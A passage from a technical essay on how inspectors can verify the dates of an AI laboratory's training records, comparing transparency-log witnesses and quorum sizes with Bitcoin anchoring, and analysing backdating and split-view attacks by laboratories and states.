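        56        36        76        64
       /  \      /  \      /  \
     17    42  58    93  25    70
     Mon  Tue  Wed  Thu
```

The inclusion proof for Thursday's record is 58 on the left, 56 on the left and 87 on the right. An inspector combines these with the record's hash, as in the smaller tree, and gets the root, 13.

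Now suppose an inspector saved a checkpoint on Wednesday evening, when the log had three entries and its root was 85. To prove that the log has only grown since then, the operator sends 58, 93, 56 and 87. The inspector combines 56 with 58 and gets the old root, 85, then uses the same two numbers with 93 and 87 to calculate the new root, 13. Because 56 and 58 go into both calculations, the first three entries must be the same in both trees. If the operator had changed Tuesday's entry from 42 to 43, 56 would have become 63, and combining 63 with 58 would have given 06 instead of 85.

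A consistency proof for a log of a billion entries contains at most 31 hashes. The number of entries fixes the shape of the tree, and a checker rejects any inclusion proof that doesn't fit the entry's stated position. Transparency logs therefore limit shapes as Buldas and Saarepera's security proof requires.

### The operator's date and the split view

The operator sets the date in the signed promise, and Laurie and colleagues don't require entries to be in date order. In 2030 the operator could accept a new record, date the promise March 2027 and add the entry at the end of the tree. Anyone with an older checkpoint could detect this from the entry's position. If a checkpoint saved in 2028 covers 40 million entries and the record is entry number 90 million, the record was not in the log in 2028. An inspector who looks only at the promise has to trust the operator as much as they would have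 to trust an ordinary timestamping authority.

Saved checkpoints help only if they all come from the same tree. A dishonest operator can create a split view by keeping two trees that agree up to some point and then differ, and signing checkpoints for both. People who see only one tree will find that every proof works. The *tlog checkpoint* specification, from the open cryptography project C2SP, forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. Such a pair proves that the operator cheated, but someone has to obtain both checkpoints.

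Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their protocol and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Other researchers proposed "gossip", in which users exchange the checkpoints they have seen. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has standardised or deployed gossip for Certificate Transparency.

A state that controls the internet providers can show people on its territory only one version of the log indefinitely. It would struggle to do the same with foreign inspectors who have saved checkpoints since 2027. An arbitrator, or a government that joins the agreement in 2029, has no old checkpoints and would need evidence from people who were watching the log at the time.

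### Collecting signatures before anyone relies on the record

Syta and colleagues proposed that witnesses provide this evidence in advance. An authority sends each new statement to a group of independent witnesses, who check it and add their signatures. Users refuse any statement with too few signatures.

They argue that checking afterwards comes too late. By the time a browser asks a log about a suspicious certificate, an attacker may already have installed malware that disables the check. An attacker who controls the user's connection can also block every honest log server, and asking a log reveals which site the user visited. Witness signatures are attached to the statement, so the user can check them offline. Signing in advance also matters for old records, because checkpoints that nobody saved in 2027 can't be compared in 2030.

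The method also has drawbacks. The authority must contact witnesses around the world before it can publish anything. Anyone can take part in gossip, but the witness group cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could enrol thousands of fake witnesses. Syta and colleagues therefore see witnessing and gossip as complementary.

Their protocol, CoSi, combines thousands of signatures into one that usually takes up less than 100 bytes. It uses a mathematical group with a public starting element *G*, chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *G<sup>x</sup>*. Each witness *i* has a secret key *x<sub>i</sub>* and a public key *X<sub>i</sub>* = *G<sup>x<sub>i</sub></sup>*. The authority arranges the witnesses in a tree with itself at the top, and each signing round has four steps:

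1. The authority announces the round, and each witness passes the announcement down to the witnesses below it.
2. Each witness picks a random secret *v<sub>i</sub>* and computes *V<sub>i</sub>* = *G<sup>v<sub>i</sub></sup>*. It multiplies this by the values from below and passes the product up. The authority ends up with *V*, the product of all the *V<sub>i</sub>*.
3. The authority hashes *V* together with the statement *S* to get a number *c*, and sends *c* and *S* down the tree.
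4. Each witness checks *S* and computes *r<sub>i</sub>* = *v<sub>i</sub>* − *c* × *x<sub>i</sub>*. The witnesses add these up on the way back to the top, which gives *r*.

The signature is the pair (*c*, *r*). A checker multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get *X*, computes *G<sup>r</sup>* × *X<sup>c</sup>*, and hashes the result with *S*. The secret keys cancel and leave *V*, so the hash should equal *c*. The authority cannot include a witness that refuses to sign, because it would need that witness's secret key to compute *r*. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them, and the checker decides whether enough remain.

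Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 machines, adding a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between witnesses to imitate a worldwide network. With 8,192 witnesses, a signing round took slightly over two seconds on average and always less than three. Collecting a separate signature from each witness became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The team also built a timestamping service in which the witnesses accept requests themselves. The paper's introduction gives the service's capacity with about 4,000 witnesses as over 120,000 requests per second, or about ten billion a day, while its results section gives 320,000 per second.

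The tests settle the question of speed, but because the researchers ran every witness themselves, the tests don't show that thousands of separate organisations would keep witnesses running for years. The laboratory could use far fewer witnesses, since it publishes one root a day and could attach 16 separate signatures to it.

In CoSi, the authority proposes a time, and witnesses should refuse to sign if it is minutes or hours away from their own clocks. This is the important check against backdating because it stops a thief who has only the authority's key from producing an acceptable timestamp for a past date.

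### What a witness signs today

C2SP's current specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, keeps the signatures separate and has each witness add its own timestamp. With a dated cosignature, a witness attests that the largest consistent tree it had seen from a given log by that time had a given root. In the specification's example, the tree has 20,852,163 entries and the date is 20 March 2023.

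The companion *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the checks a witness makes. The log's operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof linking it to the last one the witness signed. The witness checks the operator's signature, compares the old checkpoint's size with its records and verifies the proof. It saves the new checkpoint before it replies. A witness needs to keep only the latest checkpoint from each log, so one small server can watch many logs.

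transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses don't judge what the entries contain. They would cosign a checkpoint even if it covered a training record that listed only half the computing power the laboratory used.

Niels Möller, who works on the transparency log Sigsum, points out that a single cosignature proves nothing about a log's past, because it could be the witness's first. Two cosignatures from the same witness prove that every entry in the smaller tree is still in the larger one. In a later message, Möller describes this as a claim about the trees that the witness itself has signed; another witness may have signed different ones.

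The newer of the two cosignature formats lets a signer enter zero as the time if it doesn't claim to have seen the largest tree. The witness protocol forbids this, and inspectors should reject undated cosignatures. The witnesses' dates will also differ, and a dishonest witness can enter any date. If up to five witnesses may be dishonest, at least one of the six earliest cosignatures must come from an honest witness, so inspectors can rely on the checkpoint having existed by the sixth-earliest date.

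### How many cosignatures are enough

Suppose 16 witnesses watch the log and the laboratory's government controls five of them. Call the total *n*, the number of dishonest witnesses *d*, and the quorum *q*.

In 2030 the government wants a checkpoint that covers a newly written record and has cosignatures dated March 2027. Honest witnesses don't sign past dates, so it can collect only *d* of them. Backdating fails if

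*q* > *d*.

The quorum cannot be too high either, because the dishonest witnesses may refuse to sign genuine checkpoints. The honest witnesses must be able to meet the quorum alone, so *q* can be at most *n* − *d*. Here any quorum from 6 to 11 works.

A split view that starts in 2027 is harder to prevent. The operator shows tree A to some of the honest witnesses and tree B to the rest. Each honest witness signs only one tree, because no consistency proof leads from one to the other, but the dishonest ones sign both. The operator does best by dividing the honest witnesses as evenly as possible. With 11 honest witnesses, tree A gets 6 + 5 = 11 cosignatures and tree B gets 5 + 5 = 10. Both trees pass if the quorum is 10 or less. In general, the split fails if

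*q* > *d* + (*n* − *d*)/2.

For 16 witnesses, *q* must exceed 10.5, so 11 is the lowest safe quorum. It is also the highest that the 11 honest witnesses can meet. Möller derived the same condition for Sigsum in a slightly different form. The condition also agrees with a rule that Syta and colleagues take from earlier work on distributed systems, which requires at least 3*f* + 1 witnesses and a quorum of 2*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* faulty witnesses. With *f* = 5, the rule gives a minimum of 16 witnesses and a quorum of 11.

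A simple majority of witnesses can give a false sense of security. Möller warns that a quorum of five out of eight tolerates only one dishonest witness. A Sigsum example by Möller requires two of three. One dishonest witness cannot backdate a checkpoint alone, but it can sign both trees of a split view while the two honest witnesses each sign a different one, so both trees get the required two signatures.

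A split view helps the laboratory backdate records by letting it prepare parallel histories. Inspectors can prevent this within a single tree by giving each day's record one fixed position, but with two trees the laboratory can put a different record in that position in each. The laboratory can maintain up to (*n* − *d*)/(*q* − *d*) trees, rounded down.

| Quorum out of 16 | Conflicting trees that can all pass | Honest witnesses that can be offline if all five dishonest ones refuse to sign |
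|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |

A quorum of 6 prevents later backdating, but the laboratory could still keep 11 versions of its history from the start. Raising the quorum to 11 limits it to one version, but the log then stalls if the government's witnesses refuse to sign while even one honest witness is offline. An agreement could ease this tradeoff by adding witnesses or by giving the log a few days to collect cosignatures.

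The quorum also depends on everyone relying on the same witnesses. Möller notes that if two parties trust entirely different sets, the log operator can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. Two governments that each trusted only their own witnesses would be exposed to this. He suggests making a split harder to maintain by having the operator commit to a checkpoint before learning which witness is asking for it. In the current protocol, the operator chooses which witness to send the checkpoint to, so it always knows the witness beforehand.

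Witnesses may keep only the roots of a log's tree, so they may be unable to show what a second, conflicting tree contained. *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, a discussion of a proposed system for web certificates, describes mirrors that also hold the entries. Each mirror would follow one view of the log, and anyone could read the conflicting entries.

### Keys stolen before the day of checking

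For old records, *d* must include every witness key that the government controls, has stolen or can break by the day the record is checked, because anyone who has a key can use it to sign any date. Suppose the government controls five witnesses in 2027. To backdate a checkpoint, it needs to steal only one more key by 2030 if the quorum is 6, but six more if the quorum is 11.

Preparing in 2027 makes one stolen key enough to get two conflicting trees accepted, even with a quorum of 11. The operator runs a split view, showing tree A to six honest witnesses and tree B to the other five. With the five dishonest witnesses, tree B gets ten cosignatures, one short of the quorum. In 2030 the government steals a key from one of the six witnesses that saw tree A and uses it to add an eleventh cosignature to tree B, dated 2027. Both trees now pass, and the laboratory can reveal whichever is more convenient.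 The stolen key raises *d* to 6, so by the formula the quorum must be above 6 + 10/2 = 11, but only ten honest witnesses are left to meet it. To withstand three stolen keys as well as the five dishonest witnesses, an agreement would need at least 25 witnesses and a quorum of 17.

A break in the signature scheme is worse, since it could expose all the keys at once. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* recommends the ML-DSA-44 signature scheme for new systems because, unlike the older Ed25519, it resists quantum computers.

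Witnesses can also use forward-secure signatures, in which the signer regularly replaces its secret key and erases the old one. A thief who steals the key in 2030 then cannot sign as if it were 2027. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) lists forward security as a requirement for quorums whose signers use changing keys. Forward security protects the keys of honest witnesses, but a dishonest witness can secretly keep its old keys.

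Inspectors who saved or printed a cosigned checkpoint in 2027 need none of this, because they can reject any tree that conflicts with their copy, however many cosignatures the tree has.

### Which witnesses count as independent

The formulas depend on *d*, which nobody can measure directly. Sixteen witnesses with different names may be controlled by far fewer people. *Log diversity requirements group at the CT policy days* (Messeri, 2017), a set of notes posted online from a meeting about Certificate Transparency, lists four ways in which logs can differ: the company that runs them, the governments that can influence that company, the software, and the infrastructure and its staff. Witnesses can differ in the same ways.

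One way to apply it is to ask how many witnesses each government, cloud company and software supplier could make sign falsely. Suppose one government controls five witnesses, and four others rent servers from a cloud company that must obey it. Then *d* is nine, so stopping backdating takes a quorum of at least ten, but only seven honest witnesses remain to meet it. Under the agreement, the four rented witnesses could count as one. That would leave 13 witnesses, six of them under the government's control, and a quorum of seven would stop backdating, though no quorum would stop a live split.

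Shared software can make honest witnesses fail together. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* warns of an error that can occur when a witness handles two requests at once. The witness checks a smaller checkpoint and a larger one, saves the larger, then overwrites it with the smaller. It then has no record of the newest entries, and a dishonest log operator could replace them. If all 16 witnesses ran the same faulty program, the operator could do this to each of them. A supplier that can install updates on every witness is more dangerous. In an existing network of 15 witness devices, each device has its own custodian, but transparency.dev acknowledges that trust in all of them rests on a single team's reputation.

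Inspectors can also set rules about where cosignatures come from. Syta and colleagues suggest dividing witnesses into geopolitical regions, each with its own quorum, and requiring a certain number of regions to meet theirs. Suppose there are three regions, each region's quorum is a majority of its witnesses, and a checkpoint needs quorums from two regions. A government that controls one region cannot backdate a record without help from another. But it can still create a split view if its own region cosigns both trees, the second region cosigns tree A, and the third cosigns tree B. Requiring quorums from three of four regions would stop both attacks if the other three regions were honest.

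### Comparing checkpoints before signing

In the designs so far, witnesses sign without asking what the others have seen. Kong and colleagues designed CTng, an extension of Certificate Transparency, so that its monitors compare first. Monitors are organisations that download and check a log's entries, and in CTng they also act as witnesses. In each period they proceed as follows:

1. The log's operator sends its checkpoint and new entries to every monitor.
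2. A monitor forwards the first valid checkpoint it receives to the other monitors.
3. It waits for twice the longest time that a message can take, or longer if the monitors are not all directly connected.
4. If a conflicting checkpoint arrives, the monitor keeps the pair as proof of misbehaviour. Otherwise it signs.

The wait ensures that two honest monitors never sign different checkpoints for the same period. Suppose monitor 1 forwards checkpoint A at noon and messages take at most ten seconds, so monitor 2 has A by ten seconds past noon. If monitor 2 received a conflicting checkpoint B before A, it forwarded B immediately, so B reaches monitor 1 within 20 seconds of noon, before monitor 1 signs. If monitor 2 receives B after A, it detects the conflict and doesn't sign B.

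One honest signature is therefore enough to rule out a split view. If at most *f* monitors are dishonest, CTng needs only *f* + 1 signatures, provided there are at least 2*f* + 1 monitors in total. If the laboratory's government controls five of the 16 monitors, the minimum quorum falls from 11 to 6. With 16 monitors, the system could tolerate up to seven dishonest ones.

In tests on virtual machines, 32 monitors agreed within about 33 seconds when the design allowed for three dishonest ones. Allowing for eight raised the time to about 67 seconds, or 35 with a more efficient way of sending the entries. Kong and colleagues used synthetic data and left a complete formal proof of security and tests on real, widely spread networks to future work.

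Unlike ordinary witnessing, CTng assumes that message delays and clock drift have known limits, and that dishonest monitors can't cut honest ones off from each other. A state that controls networks could break these assumptions by delaying messages between two groups of monitors until each group has signed a different checkpoint. Browsers need fresh data, but a laboratory that publishes one root a day could have monitors wait several hours. The state would then have to keep the groups apart for hours, which their operators would probably notice.

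Comparing checkpoints doesn't protect against keys stolen later. With a quorum of 6, a government that controls five monitors could sign a checkpoint in 2030 for a period in 2027 by stealing only one more key. This matters more for an arbitrator who sees the records for the first time than for browsers, which fetch and store the signed checkpoints every period. A quorum of 8 would leave the government three keys short, even if it had tried to prepare a second tree in 2027, and the honest monitors could still reach 8 with three of them offline.

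## Anchoring records in a blockchain

Witness signatures are reliable only while the witnesses' keys stay secret, and a state has years to steal them. A hash in the Bitcoin blockchain doesn't have this weakness, because its date is supported by a very large amount of computation rather than a signature.

### Blocks, miners and the work behind them

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Thousands of computers, called nodes, keep the same list of payments, divided into numbered blocks. Each block has an 80-byte header containing the hash of the previous header, the root of a Merkle tree of the block's payments, the time, a difficulty target and a freely chosen number called the nonce.

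Miners compete to add the next block. They try one nonce after another until the header's hash falls below the target, and the winner currently receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees. The earlier toy function, which keeps the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b* + 11, can illustrate this search. The miner combines the previous block's hash with the new root, then combines the result with the nonce, and the block is valid only if the final hash is below 10. If the previous hash is 04 and the root is 31, the first step gives 40. Nonces 0 to 9 all fail, and nonce 10 succeeds with a hash of 01.

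| Block | Root | Nonce and hash | Hash with the old nonce after a forgery in block 1 | New nonce and hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (forged: 35) | 10, 01 | 85 | 13, 06 |
| 2 | 77 | 5, 05 | 50 | 13, 06 |
| 3 | 64 | 10, 03 | 12 | 9, 05 |

Changing the root in block 1 invalidates the block's hash, so the forger has to search for a new nonce. Block 2 includes block 1's hash, so the forger must also redo block 2 and every block after it. Meanwhile, other miners keep adding blocks to the real chain. Nodes follow the valid chain that took the most total work, so the forged chain has to overtake the real one.

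In the toy version, one try in ten succeeds. Bitcoin's actual difficulty was 145.09 trillion after the adjustment of 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). At that difficulty, a block takes about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> tries, or 2<sup>79</sup>, which the world's miners make in about ten minutes.

### From the laboratory's log to a block

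A payment can carry a hash into a block, but paying separately for every file would be expensive. OpenTimestamps, the free service that Todd released in 2016, combines any number of hashes into one payment. Suppose the laboratory uses it for the log of 3 March 2027.

1. The laboratory's computer adds a random number to the log's hash and hashes the two together, so that the service doesn't learn the original hash.
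2. It sends the result to several calendar servers. These combine everything that arrives within about a second into a Merkle tree and promise to anchor the root.
3. Each server later combines its waiting roots into a larger tree and puts that tree's root, 32 bytes long, into a Bitcoin payment.
4. A miner includes the payment in a block, so the block's header now depends on the log.
5. The laboratory downloads the rest of the path from the server and stores it with the log.

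In 2030 the inspectors hash the log and follow the path as they would in any Merkle tree. The result should match the root in the header of the block identified in the proof. They get that header from their own node, so they don't need the server. In Todd's example, the path from a file containing "Hello World!" runs through eleven neighbouring hashes in the payment tree to block 358,391, from May 2015.

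A server can lose a hash or go offline, but it cannot put the hash into a block that miners have already finished. Until the laboratory completes step 5, its proof depends on the server's records, so using several servers and downloading the path promptly reduce the risk of losing the proof.

OpenTimestamps doesn't prevent parallel histories or guarantee the order of entries. Todd notes that guaranteeing the order would take a dedicated chain of payments, which would add cost and complexity. Such a chain could also limit the laboratory to one history. An agreement could require the laboratory to spend one designated coin each day and put that day's root in the payment, and nodes would reject any attempt to spend the same coin twice.

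### Reading a date from the miners' clocks

The miner of a block chooses the time in its header, but that time must be later than the median of the previous eleven blocks' times, and nodes reject a block dated more than two hours ahead of their own clocks. A block can therefore be dated earlier than the one before it. Fassbender (2026), in *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, cites block 156,114, which is dated about two hours before its predecessor.

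Todd (2016), in *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, worked out a date that is safe even if some miners lie. Dishonest miners give their blocks the earliest time allowed, and honest ones give roughly the true time. Todd allows honest miners an error of up to two hours, to cover faulty time servers and mistakes over daylight saving. The checker looks at *N* blocks, starting with the one that contains the hash, and calculates

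safe date = latest time shown in the *N* blocks + 2 hours.

If the latest time in seven blocks is 15:10 on 3 March, the log existed by 17:10. The rule works if an honest miner found at least one of the blocks. If dishonest miners hold a share *q* of the mining power, the chance of that is

1 − *q<sup>N</sup>*.

When *q* is one half, seven blocks give 99% confidence, ten give 99.9% and twenty give 99.9999%. Six blocks give 99.99% confidence against a single rogue group with a fifth of the mining power.

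Tom Harding objected on the developers' mailing list that *q<sup>N</sup>* is only the chance of finding *N* blocks in a row straight away. Dishonest miners could build a private branch and keep extending it even after falling behind, so with half the mining power they would eventually succeed for any *N*. Todd conceded that his formula assumes miners won't sacrifice income on blocks that may never join the main chain. But if they do and their branch loses, an up-to-date node will reject the timestamp, and only a checker cut off from the main chain would accept it.

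Harding then corrected his own objection, because the formula he had suggested gave the dishonest miners unlimited time. He proposed calculating the probability that they would build *N* blocks before the honest miners did. With half the mining power, the dishonest miners would do so half the time, however large *N* is. With a fifth of the power and *N* at six, the probability is about 1.2%, compared with 0.006% under Todd's formula.

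Todd's reply is largely sufficient for the laboratory's logs. By 2030, any race between branches from March 2027 will have ended long ago, and the inspectors' node will hold only the winning branch. Miners who succeeded briefly would also gain little, because the median of eleven blocks is usually about an hour old. The first dishonest block can therefore be dated only about an hour early, which the two-hour allowance covers. To shift a date by weeks, miners would have to keep the timestamps of many consecutive blocks from advancing normally, which takes a majority of the mining power.

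### A state with most of the mining power

Todd calls the situation "hopeless" once dishonest miners hold more than half of the mining power, because they can ignore every honest block. They then have to move their block times forward by only about a second per block to satisfy the median rule.

Suppose a state gains a slight majority of the mining power in March 2027. Blocks then arrive about every 20 minutes because only half the machines contribute to the chain, as *Zawy's alternating timestamp attack* (2024) explains for a similar attack. In 28 days the state adds 2,016 blocks but moves the chain's clock forward by only 34 minutes, so a log written on the last day can carry a date from the first day. The clock cannot fall behind by more than the length of the attack, so a laboratory can backdate a log by three years in 2030 only if the state started the attack in 2027.

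Bitcoin's difficulty rule makes this require a lot of computation. After every 2,016 blocks, nodes compare the times of the first and last block and adjust the difficulty so that the next 2,016 should take two weeks. If the recorded times span only 34 minutes, the difficulty rises by the maximum factor of four.

| Stage of the attack | Time per block | Length of stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first rise | 20 minutes | 28 days |
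| After the first rise | 80 minutes | 112 days |
| After the second rise | 5 hours 20 minutes | 448 days |
| After the third rise | 21 hours 20 minutes | about 5 years |

The state's electricity bill would stay the same, but its income would fall from about $13 million a day to $210,000 at the late November 2026 price of about $59,000 per bitcoin, even if people kept buying bitcoin when a payment took a day.

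The state can exploit a flaw in the difficulty rule, which compares only the dates of the first and last blocks of a period. If it dates the last block two weeks after the first and keeps the dates of all the others early, the difficulty stays the same. One late date hardly affects the median of the last eleven, so the next block can be dated early March 2027 again. Over three years, the dates on the ordinary blocks would advance by less than a day.

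Developers call this flaw the time-warp bug. They worry mainly that miners could use it to lower the difficulty and collect new coins faster. A simulation in *Great Consensus Cleanup Revival* uses the same pattern of dates. *BIP 54* (2024), a draft change to Bitcoin's rules, would fix the bug. It would prevent miners from dating a period's first block more than two hours before the previous period's last block, as Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue Consensus Cleanup* explains. The state would then have to let the clock advance by about two weeks per period or accept a higher difficulty.

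With or without the flaw, the state would be doing this in public, because anyone running a node in April 2027 would see new blocks dated early March. If the inspectors' node recorded when each block arrived, they could ignore the miners' dates. Fassbender likewise treats the block's number as what an anchor proves and its time as extra information.

### Rewriting three years of blocks

A state that did nothing in 2027 would have to replace the blocks themselves. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts total mining power for the third quarter of 2026 at about 940 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 940 billion billion tries per second, with about two-thirds of it in three countries. In the table, I assume the total stayed at 940 EH/s for three years and miners elsewhere keep mining.

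| Country | Mining power there (EH/s) | Extra power needed for a majority | Power needed to redo three years in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 345 (36.7%) | 250 | 3,415 |
| Russia | 162 (17.2%) | 616 | 3,598 |
| China | 115 (12.2%) | 710 | 3,645 |

The last column combines three years of the whole network's work with the year of work that the other countries' miners would add in the meantime. To match that total within the year, the United States would need about ten times the mining power it hosts, Russia 22 times and China 32 times.

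Renting the whole network's computing power for three years would also cost about $33 billion at late November 2026 rates, if that many machines were available. *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, reports that miners then earned $29.36 a day for each thousandth of an exahash per second and that the network ran at 1,033 EH/s, which works out to about $30 million a day. A successful rewrite would undo three years of payments around the world. Inspectors could still reject it if they had saved the original headers, which take up less than 13 megabytes for all three years.

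Gaining a temporary majority of mining power is much more plausible. China hosted 60–75% of mining before banning it in 2021, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Mining Geography*. Control is more concentrated than the machines, because most miners join pools, and pool operators usually assemble the blocks and choose their timestamps. Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution* reports that the three largest pools find more than half of all blocks. A government could give orders to a pool on its territory, but machine owners abroad could move to another pool once the dates looked wrong.

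### Misleading a checker

A state can fool one checker far more easily than the whole network. For example, an arbitrator might come to the laboratory's country in 2030, set up a new node and connect it through a local internet provider. The provider could let the node reach only state-run computers, which would send it a forged chain.

If the arbitrator checked only the log's block and the next six, a state with China's 115 EH/s of mining power could forge all seven in about ten and a half hours at the November 2026 difficulty. Todd therefore warns against putting block headers in the timestamp itself, especially because one forged block could support any number of false timestamps.

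A node that checks the whole chain is harder to fool, but false dates would help the state here too. It could copy the real chain until March 2027 and then date its own blocks so that every 2,016 appear to have taken eight weeks, which would cut the difficulty by a factor of four each time. With 115 EH/s, the state would need about five and a half months to bring the forged chain's dates up to 2030, whereas matching the real chain's work would take nearly 25 years.

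The forged chain would contain far less work than the real one, so a single honest connection would expose it. The local state wouldn't control the connection in another country, so the arbitrator could take the log and its proof there to check them. The node would then find the real chain and reject the forgery. A colleague abroad could also read the hash of a recent block to the arbitrator over a secure line for comparison. The arbitrator should bring the node's software from abroad too, since a state that controls the connection could supply an altered version.

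Looking up the block on a public website is weaker because, as Fassbender points out, two websites may agree without either having shown the work behind its chain. Under the draft's rules, a checker who cannot establish that a block belongs to the chain with the most work must call the timestamp "unverifiable". The checker also must not get the headers from the service that issued the timestamp.

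### Blockchains secured by staked money

Ethereum, the largest blockchain without miners, relies on people who lock up money as a stake and sign blocks. Anyone who signs two conflicting blocks loses part of their stake. Each block belongs to a numbered twelve-second slot, which fixes its date, so a majority of signers can't make the recorded time lag behind real time, as a majority of miners can.

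Old keys are the weak point, because by 2030 many of the people who signed blocks in March 2027 will have withdrawn their money and will have none left at stake. If a state buys or steals enough of their keys, it can sign a different history from that month onwards at very little cost. Inspectors who have followed the chain since 2027 can reject the false history from their own records, but a newcomer, such as an arbitrator who arrives in 2030, needs a recent block hash from someone trustworthy. Stolen witness keys pose the same problem, although Ethereum has many more signers.

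Fassbender requires at least six blocks for a Bitcoin timestamp, including the one that contains the hash, and warns against applying that number to other blockchains. Each of those needs its own estimate of what it would cost to rewrite its history. For a proof-of-stake chain, that cost depends largely on what has happened to the old keys.

### Separating the log from its timeline

Fassbender's paper is an Internet-Draft, a proposal without the status of a standard. Fassbender works for Umarise, which runs an anchoring service, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. The draft deals with transparency services, which log signed statements about digital files. Under the existing standard, the service itself records when it added each entry, so, in the draft's words, "the system that manages the evidence also manages the timeline." The operator could therefore backdate entries or show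 different versions of the log to different users (a "split view").

In the draft's main example, an AI laboratory registers model weights and safety evaluations. Regulators ask how they can be sure that the laboratory didn't register the weights after the evaluation was already public. The service anchors each statement in Bitcoin, or regularly anchors the root of the whole log there. The regulators then know that the weights existed before a particular block, whatever date the operator wrote.

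An anchor cannot reveal missing entries. A bare root also doesn't identify the log it came from, so two different anchored roots prove a split view only if they are tied to the same log and size. The draft therefore recommends anchoring a fuller checkpoint that includes the service's name, the log's size and a reference to the previous checkpoint. It also states that the author's published checking tool takes block headers from a single website, which makes every result "unverifiable" under the draft's rules.

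Anchoring also makes a log with witnesses more secure. A state that steals witness keys in 2030 can sign a checkpoint dated 2027, but it can't put those signatures into a block from 2027. For this to work, the anchor must cover the complete set of cosignatures. If it covers only the root, the laboratory could anchor two conflicting trees in 2027 and use a stolen key to add the missing signature to one of them later.

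### Cost, delay and the survival of a currency

Anchoring costs the laboratory almost nothing. OpenTimestamps lists four free default servers that rely on donations, and either government could run its own. Todd says an anchor usually takes a few hours, and a single block can be slow to arrive. 品傳媒 reported that the network went 98 minutes without a new block on 26 November 2026. These delays hardly matter for a daily log. If the inspectors need an exact time, or a court wants the legal presumption that European law gives to qualified timestamps, the laboratory can also get a signed token.

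Anchoring's dependence on a currency is a more serious objection. Miners' income comes almost entirely from new coins, with fees adding only 0.61% in the period BTC Mining Markets reviewed. The number of new coins per block halves about every four years, so there will be less money to pay for mining unless the price or fees rise. Difficulty fell by about 20% between October 2025 and June 2026 before partly recovering, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). Philpot attributes the fall in mining power mainly to the lower price, but also to mining companies moving their money and power into AI.

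A collapse in mining power would weaken new timestamps more than old ones. Suppose mining power stays at 940 EH/s until 2030 and then falls by nine-tenths. A state that bought 940 EH/s of idle machines would still need over three years to replace the blocks since March 2027, because a fall in price doesn't reduce the work already in them. But it would immediately have a large majority of the mining power, so it could hold back the dates of new blocks. The two governments would then need another anchor for new logs, but the inspectors could still rely on their saved headers for the old ones.

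## Backdating and state control in deployed systems

The *New York Times* has carried timestamping hashes since 1995, and people have anchored files in Bitcoin on a large scale since 2017. Witness networks are newer and much smaller. No state is known to have attacked any of the three, so their record shows only that they can run for years in ordinary conditions. Website certificates provide better evidence on backdating. In 2016 the Chinese certificate authority WoSign admitted to backdating 64 certificates, after outsiders compared its dates with those in public logs.

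### Services in use

Haber and Stornetta worked at the research company Bellcore, which turned their method into a business called Surety in 1994. Haber told Stuart Popejoy in the interview *Genesis of Blockchain* that Surety began printing its hashes in 1995, in a small classified advertisement in the Sunday *New York Times*. According to BSV Blockchain's *The little-known history of blockchain, as told by its inventors*, Surety builds a Merkle tree from each week's hashes and prints the root.

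It is unclear from published accounts whether the advertisement still appears. A writer for the legal blog Letters Blogatory noticed it in July 2018, and BSV Blockchain reported, apparently in 2021, that the printing continued. Surety's undated web page *Long-Term and Independent Proof of Record Integrity* describes it in the present tense. Anyone with a recent Sunday edition could check. If Surety missed no week between 1995 and 2021, libraries hold about 1,350 of its hashes.

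Surety claims that nobody, itself included, can backdate a timestamp. This is true only for weeks whose hash has already been printed in the newspaper, because Surety could still fork its chain between one Sunday's publication and the next. Surety also calls the newspaper an "extra measure of security", a description that Just objected to.

The business stayed small. Haber told BSV Blockchain that companies were content to rely on file dates and deal with discrepancies as they came up. Because the service has had few customers, few disputes have tested it, and no government is known to have tried to replace the printed copies.

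OpenTimestamps has worked on a much larger scale. In 2017 Todd used it to timestamp 750 million files held by the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, as Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reported. In a single Merkle tree of that size, a proof for any one file needs only 30 hashes. The files included books, films and software but not yet the archive's snapshots of web pages, according to Digital Journal. Dozens of companies use OpenTimestamps, according to slides from a 2024 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference.

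Keeping the proofs available has been harder than making them. A social media user called verpcr told Todd that the page with the archive's timestamps had been down for over five years. Todd replied that integration of the two services had not progressed. He said it would work best with the archive's cooperation, and he understood that some people there wanted nothing to do with Bitcoin. The hash is still in its block, but anyone without a saved proof would have to rebuild the tree to connect a file to it. A laboratory could lose its proofs in the same way, or falsely claim that it had.

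A signed token can also outlast the service that issued it. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, launched a timestamping service in 2020 and ended it on 31 January 2022 after a budget review. WIPO says owners can still check their tokens with open-source tools, and calls the tokens "indefinitely valid". That claim holds for a signed token only if the owner re-stamps it before the signature scheme fails.

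Witness networks have the shortest track record. Certificate Transparency is mature, and Chrome has required log receipts for all new website certificates since 2018, but its logs work without witness cosignatures. The witness network described earlier has 15 devices, whereas Syta and colleagues simulated 8,192 witnesses. Fifteen could be enough for one laboratory's daily root. Nobody has seen how the custodians would respond to a court order to sign a false date, or whether they would notice if a state stole their keys.

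### Faults that look like fraud

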